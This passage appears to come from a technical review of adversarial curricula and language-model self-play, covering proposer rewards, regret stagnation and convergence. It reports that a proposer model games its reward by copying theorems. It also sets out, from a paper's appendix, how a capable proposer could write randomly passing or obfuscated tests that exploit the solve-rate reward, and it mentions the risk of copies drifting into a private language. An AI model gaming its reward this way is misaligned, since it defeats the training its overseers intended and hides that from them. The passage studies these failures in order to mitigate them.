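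In the experiments with T-mazes and levels where the learner could see nothing, regret-based replay trained almost entirely on the uninformative levels, even though it used exact regret. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test mazes. The replay learner still solved many test mazes, despite training almost entirely on levels where it could see nothing.

In another test, the learner chooses among 64 levers. The correct lever pays 1 and any other pays −1. The learner can see which lever is correct on visible levels but not on hidden ones, where the rewards are ten times larger. A uniform guess on a hidden level has an expected return of 10 · (1 − 63)/64, or about −9.7, compared with 10 for the correct lever, so its regret is about 19.7. Always pulling a wrong lever on a visible level gives a regret of only 2. On hidden levels, ReMiDi and regret-based replay both chose the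 correct lever about once in 64 attempts, which is the best any learner can do. On visible levels, ReMiDi was always right, while regret-based replay failed because it had almost never practised them.

The last test uses four simulated robots. Some levels ask the robot to walk forward while the level distorts its actions. Others end after the robot either guesses a hidden action or doesn't, with a large reward or penalty. The scores are for walking without any distortion:

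| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-based replay | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Minimax replay | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Training on regret did no better here than minimax training. Both methods trained mostly on the guessing levels, where a large penalty leads to both a low score and high regret.

Beukman and colleagues built these tests to produce irreducible regret, but acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Often one policy can do well on every level, so all the regret is reducible. Inaccurate estimates of regret can also reduce the problem. In PAIRED, for instance, an antagonist with the same limited view has to guess too, so the estimate for a T-maze can be well below 1. The researchers expect the problem to matter more as estimates improve and environments hide more from the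 agent.

### Does training reach an equilibrium?

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR and ReMiDi all start from an equilibrium. Gradient training may not reach one, even in a very simple game. Let one player choose a number x to make x·y small, and the other choose y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both follow their gradients with step size η,

x ← x − η·y and y ← y + η·x

then each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². The players circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it. With η = 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 64% in 100 steps. Jiang and colleagues saw a mild version of such cycling in PAIRED's mazes. The adversary's payoff fell as the learner adapted, then rose when the adversary found new mazes that separated the two agents.

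A penalty of (α/2)·y² on the second player changes the outcome. The updates then spiral inwards if the steps are small enough. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use a related idea to prove a convergence result. They argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach an equilibrium because its learner and adversary are both neural networks, and theory offers little assurance for games of that kind. They replace the adversary's network with a list of probabilities y, one for each level in a fixed, finite set. The game becomes

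min over the learner's weights, max over y of: Σᵢ yᵢ · sᵢ + α · H(y)

where sᵢ is the learner's score on level i, such as its regret, and H(y) is the entropy of the list. The entropy term gives the adversary a single best answer to any learner, one that makes each probability proportional to e^(sᵢ/α). For the running example with α = 0.5, this gives the following shares of training:

| Level | With minimax payoffs | With true regret |
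|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6% | 9% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
| Hard | 37% | 54% |
| Impossible | 37% | 7% |

The adversary also has to learn much faster than the learner to stay close to its best response as the learner changes. Under these conditions, Monette and colleagues prove that, for any chosen ε, the algorithm finds a policy at which the gradient of the objective, with the adversary at its best response, is smaller than ε. The bound on the number of steps includes a 1/ε⁴ term, so halving ε can multiply the bound by up to 16. The proof also assumes bounded rewards, a smooth policy network, and a minimum probability for every action and every level.

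This is weaker than a guarantee of good play. The theorem guarantees that some policy reached during training meets the condition, but the last one may not. A small gradient also doesn't imply a high score, as the long chain of states in the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues shows. The theorem also covers an adversary rewarded with the negative of the learner's return, and in the table that adversary still devotes 74% of training to Hard and Impossible. Convergence therefore rules out endless cycling, but training that converges can still stall.

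The practical version, NCC, departs from the theory. It replaces low-scoring levels with new ones during training in most environments, uses PPO, and can rank levels by a general form of learnability. Over ten runs, it had the best results in ordinary grid mazes, and with exact regret it did far better than the other methods on the worst solvable levels. Its largest gain over earlier methods came in XLand-Minigrid, but only with learnability as the score, which the theorem doesn't cover. In Craftax, it did about as well as a generalised version of SFL. The experiments support the algorithm, but they don't show that the convergence guarantee produced the gains.

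### When the learner itself deteriorates

In all these explanations, the fault lies in the choice of levels or the game between the players, but the learner's network may also lose its ability to learn from the levels it receives. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks with small, medium and large versions. They ran each method five times, and most runs lasted 2 billion steps.

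Under PLR, the network's weights kept growing. In the larger tasks, its predictions also became worse at ranking good outcomes above bad ones, and its internal representations of different situations became more alike. These changes were strongest in the large version, where performance was poorest. There, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the learner rarely solved and that had low learnability. The pattern resembles regret stagnation, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim that the regret was irreducible. A deteriorating learner could also produce this pattern, because PLR's scores come from the learner's own prediction errors.

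They then changed the learner but kept the same rule for choosing levels. One change, weight clipping, keeps each weight within a fixed range. The other has the network predict probabilities for a set of possible returns instead of a single number. Together, the changes improved results with PLR, SFL and ACCEL. In the large tasks, clipping accounted for most of the gain. When they extended PLR training on small tasks to 5 billion steps, the ordinary learner's return declined after 2 billion, while the stabilised learner's continued to rise.

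With the total number of steps held constant, results improved as the number of parallel environments rose to 2,048, but improved little more at 4,096. The stabilised learner did better than the ordinary one with both 128 and 2,048 environments.

The evidence comes from one benchmark and one learning algorithm, and the researchers don't claim that weight growth causes the decline. The same changes also helped learners that trained on random levels, with no adversary and no scores. Some of the decline may therefore come from a general weakness of long reinforcement learning runs rather than from the curriculum, and choosing better levels would not fix that part.

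## Does the same stall arise when language models write their own training tasks?

Most of the adversaries described so far built mazes, terrain or websites. Researchers also train language models on tasks that a language model writes, as SPADE does with its games. A proposer, also called a challenger or conjecturer, writes a question or a programming task, and a solver attempts it. Often a single model plays both roles under different instructions. The proposer corresponds to the adversary, the solver to the learner, and each task to a level.

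In a typical round, the solver makes several attempts at a task, often 8 or 16, and a checker scores each one. The checker may be a program that runs code, a proof checker, a second model that grades answers, or a vote among the solver's own answers. Training then uses the average reward of the group as the baseline:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − mean reward of the group

If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the solver learns nothing from the task, just as a maze learner gets no gradient when the goal is walled off.

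Tasks can go wrong in more ways than mazes can. The proposer may write a false theorem, a question that lacks necessary information, or a program that prints something different each time it runs. Some of these tasks waste the solver's practice, as an unsolvable maze does, because every attempt fails. Others can make the solver worse because the checker gives wrong feedback. For example, if a vote among the solver's own answers decides what counts as correct, the solver can earn full marks on a meaningless question as long as its answers agree.

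### An openly minimax game

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer the minimax objective directly. A reward model, a network that grades answers, scores the solver's answers to a question q. The proposer's reward is −V(q), where V(q) is the average score. As with the maze adversary, this reward does not depend on whether the solver improves.

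The paper prints three of the proposer's questions. The first, from iteration 500, is about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. The second, from iteration 1,000, is to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank of air. The third, from iteration 1,500, is to create a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver's answers to the last two begin with a warning that the task may be impossible. Three examples are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the drift that the incentive argument predicts.

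One of the two additions that keep the questions meaningful is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kuba and colleagues credit it with preventing the proposer from writing meaningless strings, but some runs still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver often answered in Python even when the question had nothing to do with programming.

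The other addition is a quality score. The original model, kept fixed, checks each question and answer against seven criteria and gives a point for each. With V_Q as the average quality score, the proposer's reward becomes

−V(q) + V_Q(q)

The solver earns the quality score too, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Two of the seven criteria, whether the task is identifiable and whether the wording is clear, concern only the question. The other five concern the answer, so a proposer loses points for a question that the solver can't answer well, which works against the minimax term. Kuba and colleagues report that training could continue more or less indefinitely with the quality score.

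They tested a 3-billion-parameter model on a benchmark of general instructions, where another model compared its answers with the original model's. The figures are the percentages of comparisons it won. Ties count separately, so the original model would win about a third of the time against itself.

| Starting point | Ordinary training on a dataset | Self-play, minimax only | Self-play with quality score |
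|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.9 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| Model already trained on the dataset | 40.9 (no further training) | 40.0 | 43.1 |

Starting from the original model, pure minimax training did almost as well as training on a dataset. The graded scores may explain why it didn't stall at once. Even when a request is impossible, some answers can score higher than others and so provide a gradient, just as a walker that always falls can still learn to fall later. On the stronger starting model, however, the minimax version made results slightly worse, while the version with the quality score improved them unevenly. Its win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on one set of conversational questions but fell on a set of typical chatbot requests.

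### Proposer rewards compared

Other systems withhold the proposer's reward when the solver never succeeds. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one model to propose and solve coding tasks, which a program checks by running the code. Its stated aim is to propose tasks that maximise learnability. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a later paper that uses *Absolute Zero* as a baseline, the reward for difficulty is 1 − s when the solve rate s, the fraction of attempts that succeed, is strictly between 0 and 1. This reward is highest for tasks that the solver almost never solves, whereas the learnability score p(1 − p) is highest when p is one half.

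R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no external checker and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Its proposer gets the most reward when about half of the solver's answers match that one, and loses reward for repetitive questions, according to *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer an all-or-nothing reward. In arithmetic and algebra, the proposer earns 1 unless the solver's answers are all the same or all different. In programming, the proposer also writes five tests and earns 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them.

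*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) returns to an objective close to minimax. A judge model scores each answer between 0 and 1, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the mean score, less a penalty for tasks that resemble others in the batch. A task in the wrong format receives a negative reward.

The table compares these rewards on the running example. It treats s as the rate at which the checker accepts the solver's answers, and leaves out penalties for repetition and format.

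| System | Proposer's reward | Easy (s = 0.9) | Medium (s = 0.3) | Hard or Impossible (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play, minimax only | −s | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 1 − s if 0 < s < 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | No difficulty reward |
| R-Zero | Highest at 50% agreement | Low | Higher | Low |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 1 if 0 < s < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| J-Zero | 1 − s | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |

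The last column is harder to interpret when voting is used, because voting measures agreement instead of success. R-Zero's proposer still gets a high reward for a question with no correct answer if half of the solver's guesses happen to agree.

J-Zero's proposer is nearly minimax, since it gets the highest reward for tasks that nobody can answer well, but the solver trains on only some of the tasks it writes. Chu and colleagues generate a large pool and keep the tasks where the judge's scores for the solver's answers vary most. If every score were 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a task's scores would be √(s(1 − s)), where s is the fraction of answers that score 1. This ranks tasks exactly as learnability does.

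The simple reward in Self-Questioning Language Models also produced gains. Over three runs with 3-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication, from 44% to 60% on linear equations, and from 32% to 39% on programming problems. A baseline rewarded for correct formatting reached 83% on multiplication and 55% on linear equations, so some of the improvement didn't depend on getting better answers.

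### Breaking and repairing software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to real software. A 32-billion-parameter model starts with a working code repository, but no list of bugs or instructions for running the repository's tests.

As proposer, the model explores the repository, works out how to run the tests and then breaks the program. It submits five files:

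- a patch that introduces the bug
- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files
- a program that reads the test results
- a second patch that removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug

The same model also acts as the solver. It receives the broken program and the reverse of the second patch, which shows what the missing tests require. It earns 1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. The system restores the original test files before running them and erases the repository's history, so the solver can't pass by editing the tests or looking up the old code.

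Each bug must pass several consistency checks before the solver sees it. The tests must pass on the original program, and a minimum number must fail once the bug is in place. Weakening the tests must hide some of those failures. The bug must also change a minimum number of files, and restoring any one of them must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that each file contributes to the bug. These checks nearly guarantee that the task is solvable, since the original program passes the tests.

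If the solver fails to repair a program, the system uses the failed attempt as the starting point for a new task. The resulting bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make in ordinary work. The system doesn't repeat this step on the new bugs, because further rounds would be more likely to duplicate existing ones.

The proposer's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
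- 1 − 1.8·s otherwise

At solve rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the last line gives 0.82, 0.1 and −0.62. It looks as if the proposer should aim for bugs that the solver almost never repairs. But the system estimates s from only eight attempts. If the true solve rate is 0.1, all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the proposer then gets −0.8. For a true solve rate p, the expected reward for a valid bug is

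1 − 1.8·p − 1.8·(1 − p)⁸

This is only 0.05 at p = 0.1, peaks at 0.37 when p is about 0.26, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.5. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. With 64 attempts per bug instead of eight, the same calculation gives a target of about 0.06, so more accurate measurement would push the proposer towards harder tasks.

Over 150 training steps, self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks use real software problems described in ordinary language, which the model never saw during self-play. The self-play model stayed ahead of a model trained in the same repositories on human-written problem descriptions and tests. A solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs also did worse, which suggests that continuing to generate new tasks helps.

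The difficulty reward contributed almost nothing to these gains. When Wei and colleagues instead rewarded the proposer with 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, the results were nearly as good. They suspect that a single noisy solve rate gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug suitable. The proposer's instructions mattered more. When the researchers just asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing in reversals of past changes from the repository's history worked best. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of valid, varied tasks than for the value of a reward based on the solve rate.

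### How a proposer could earn its reward without teaching

The appendix to the same paper argues that a sufficiently capable proposer could earn the best possible reward by controlling the solve rate, even with tasks that teach the solver nothing. In chess or Go, by contrast, exploiting the rules as fully as possible means playing well.

The proposer can exploit its reward most directly by writing a test that ignores the program and passes at random, with whatever probability earns the proposer the most. The solver's expected reward is then the same whatever repair it makes, so its expected gradient is zero. This is the same coin-toss problem that affects learnability, except that here the proposer builds the randomness into the task to maximize its own reward. Any reward that depends only on the solve rate has this problem, because the proposer can set the test to produce the rate that earns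 the most.

Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't solve the problem. A test could compute a number from the text of the submitted code and pass the code only if that number is below a threshold. A given repair would get the same result every time, but different repairs would pass or fail more or less at random. The test could make an exception for the original program, so the bug would still pass the consistency checks.

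Even if the proposer couldn't change the tests, it could hide the random failure in the program itself and obscure the rest of the code so that the solver couldn't find it. Wei and colleagues call such methods dominant strategies, since they work whatever the solver does. They concede that the term isn't strictly accurate, because the solver could deliberately make the program worse, though it has no incentive to.

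A proposer can also stop teaching without such tricks, by concentrating on one narrow type of task. It might set multiplication problems and lengthen the numbers as the solver improves, or chain tasks together and require the solver to complete them all. If the solver completes each task 90% of the time, it completes a chain of 13 about 25% of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). Once it completes each task 95% of the time, a chain of 27 brings the rate back to about 25%. The chains keep getting longer, but the solver keeps practising the same skill and eventually stops improving at it.

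The mitigations limit self-play. Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on a large and varied collection of real code or documents, and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions so that it doesn't learn to exploit the reward. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless training still includes current human language, because two copies of a model could drift into a private language.

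The argument describes an ideal proposer, and 150 steps of training are too few to show whether a real one would find these strategies. Wei and colleagues suggest that even a superintelligent proposer might not find them if it were unaware of its situation.

### Plateaus in longer runs

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained for much longer and saw a proposer drift towards useless tasks. Their system tries to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical theorems, and a program called Lean checks each proof. For every theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler related one. It earns 1 − s for this task, unless the solver never succeeds or the task is among the easiest 30% in the batch.

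A third role, the guide, then scores the task for relevance and clarity, and the system multiplies the proposer's reward by this score. The guide starts as the same model as the other two roles, but its weights stay fixed during self-play.

Without the guide, over 80% of the proposer's tasks ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these statements, so it had more tasks to train on than with the guide, yet it proved fewer of the original theorems. Curves fitted to the results project that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point gap is small, but it is above the 1.1 points below which Bailey and colleagues treat gaps with caution.

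The difference was larger when they also stopped showing the proposer the unproved theorems, and self-play then did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. The reward still excluded tasks that the solver never solved, so impossible tasks can't explain this plateau. The proposer supplied many difficult, solvable tasks that didn't help with the theorems the researchers cared about.

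Keeping the proposer fixed avoided the drift, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of task the proposer produced. The full system did best, with a projected limit 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempts, its 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model proved in four attempts at each.

The solver can also cause the stall. Under one training algorithm, its attempts at any one task became nearly identical. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer receives no reward, so the proposer also stopped learning. A maze adversary similarly gets stuck when every level it builds gives it the same reward.

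*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) examines whether such growth must end. It represents theorems as a graph and shows that, if the graph is well connected, a proposer that explores it by a suitable random walk is enough for the number of proved theorems to grow exponentially. To counter the drift towards artificially complex theorems, the paper proposes a measure of the training tasks' diversity and a proposer that tries to increase that diversity.

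In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much training depends on keeping invalid tasks out. Their solver predicts what a Python program will print, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's accuracy, which is the minimax reward plus a constant. A validity check admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the check, accuracy rose from 0.14 to about 0.7 under every reward they tried. Without it, accuracy fell below 0.01, even when the solver's reward depended on the program's actual output.

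The proposer had begun to write programs whose output depended on random internal settings or other side effects. To confirm the cause, Pu and colleagues used a small artificial language in which every program has one definite output. In that language, removing the check caused no collapse as long as the solver's reward depended on the correct answer, though accuracy stayed close to where it started. Rewarding agreement among the solver's answers instead still led to a collapse.

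Even with the check in place, learning stalled. In one run, the solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stagnated. Late in training, under the strict check, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's limited ability to produce new tasks of suitable difficulty. Admitting some invalid programs didn't help. Every version of their proposer received a reward of 1 minus some measure of accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether a different kind of reward would have delayed the stagnation.

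When no program can check the answers, the judge that grades them may also limit improvement. Chu and colleagues found that J-Zero improved for about three iterations with a fixed judge and then levelled off. When they trained the judge as well, J-Zero improved through all ten iterations, whereas R-Zero and a similar system peaked at the second. The judge learned to prefer the solver's answer to the proposer's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one written in a single attempt. An independent model agreed with the preference for assembled answers only 21% of the time at first, but roughly 70% to 80% of the time later. The solver received only 150 training steps over the ten iterations, so J-Zero could still level off with longer training.

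Two studies from September 2026 replace or supplement the solve rate with more specific information. Wei, Ding and colleagues note that a proposer can make questions longer without addressing the solver's weaknesses, for instance by adding a story around the same problem. Their system, DiagEvo, uses a separate language model to compare failed attempts with ones that reached the most common answer. It records recurring causes of error, and the proposer then writes questions about them. A solver with 8 billion parameters trained this way averaged 57.4% over nine benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for R-Zero and 50.0% before training. Some of the gain may come from the separate model's own knowledge rather than from better targeting.

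In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes optimisation problems, such as planning production under limited resources. The proposer receives no reward for a problem without a valid optimal solution. For valid problems, the reward depends on their structure, such as how many constraints share variables, and this reward did better than a baseline that used the solve rate. The solver's results still affect the reward, because the system adjusts the desired structure to match problems that are moderately difficult for the solver.

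### Rewarding the direction of learning

CompassPlay, also from September 2026, rewards the proposer for tasks that would move the solver towards a chosen goal. A set of reference problems with known solutions represents the goal. The solver's loss on these problems falls as it assigns more probability to the correct solutions. Let g_ref be the gradient of that loss, and let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a correct solution to the proposed task. A small training step of size η along −g lowers the reference loss by approximately

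η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩

where the brackets denote the inner product. This quantity also grows with the length of g, so the reward uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients instead:

reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ( ‖g‖ · ‖g_ref‖ )

Suppose the solver had only two weights and g_ref were (1, 0). Three tasks, each with a solve rate of 0.3, have the gradients (3, 4), (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Absolute Zero's formula gives each task 0.7. CompassPlay gives them 0.6, 0 and −1, because a small training step on the first task would help, one on the second would have no effect, and one on the third would do harm.

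This reward comes closer than a solve rate to the incentive that minimax lacks, because it estimates whether training on a task would improve the solver. But the estimate covers only one small step, so a task that teaches a skill useful only much later may get no reward. The estimate also uses the loss on known solutions, although the solver trains by reinforcement learning, and the cosine discards the size of the improvement. Someone must also choose the reference problems. CompassPlay keeps the rule that the solve rate must lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the new reward doesn't have to exclude impossible tasks by itself.

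SOAR, an earlier system, measures progress directly by training a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and then testing it, much as SHED does with its evaluation levels. In *CompassPlay*'s comparison, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours and ended with lower accuracy than 200 steps of CompassPlay, which took 95 GPU-hours. The SOAR result comes from a single run of a reimplementation with several changes, so it is better evidence of how much compute it takes to measure progress than of how well SOAR could perform.

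The main experiment used coding tasks and a model with 7 billion parameters. The reference set contained 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. The table gives average accuracy in the last quarter of training, based on three runs for the two trained proposers and one run without proposer training.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6% | 40.5% |
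| None, only the solver's reward | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's 1 − s | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

CompassPlay scored 1.5 points higher in coding and 2.7 higher in mathematics than Absolute Zero's reward. Most of the improvement came without any reward for the proposer, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding on software bugs. CompassPlay's mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs. Absolute Zero's reward also had no access to the 32 reference problems. Computing the gradients makes each step slower, and after about 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

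The other experiment used the 3,323 theorems from Bailey and colleagues. The proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the gradient of that proof served as the reference. The proposer soon learned to earn a high reward by copying the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of its eligible tasks were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new statement differed from the old one reduced the share of near-copies to below 0.5%.

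With that correction, CompassPlay needed 93 iterations to prove as many theorems as training with the simpler 1 − s reward did in 150, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. By iteration 150, it had proved 2,031 theorems, only about 1% more than the 2,010 proved with the 1 − s reward. Each reward was tested in a single run.
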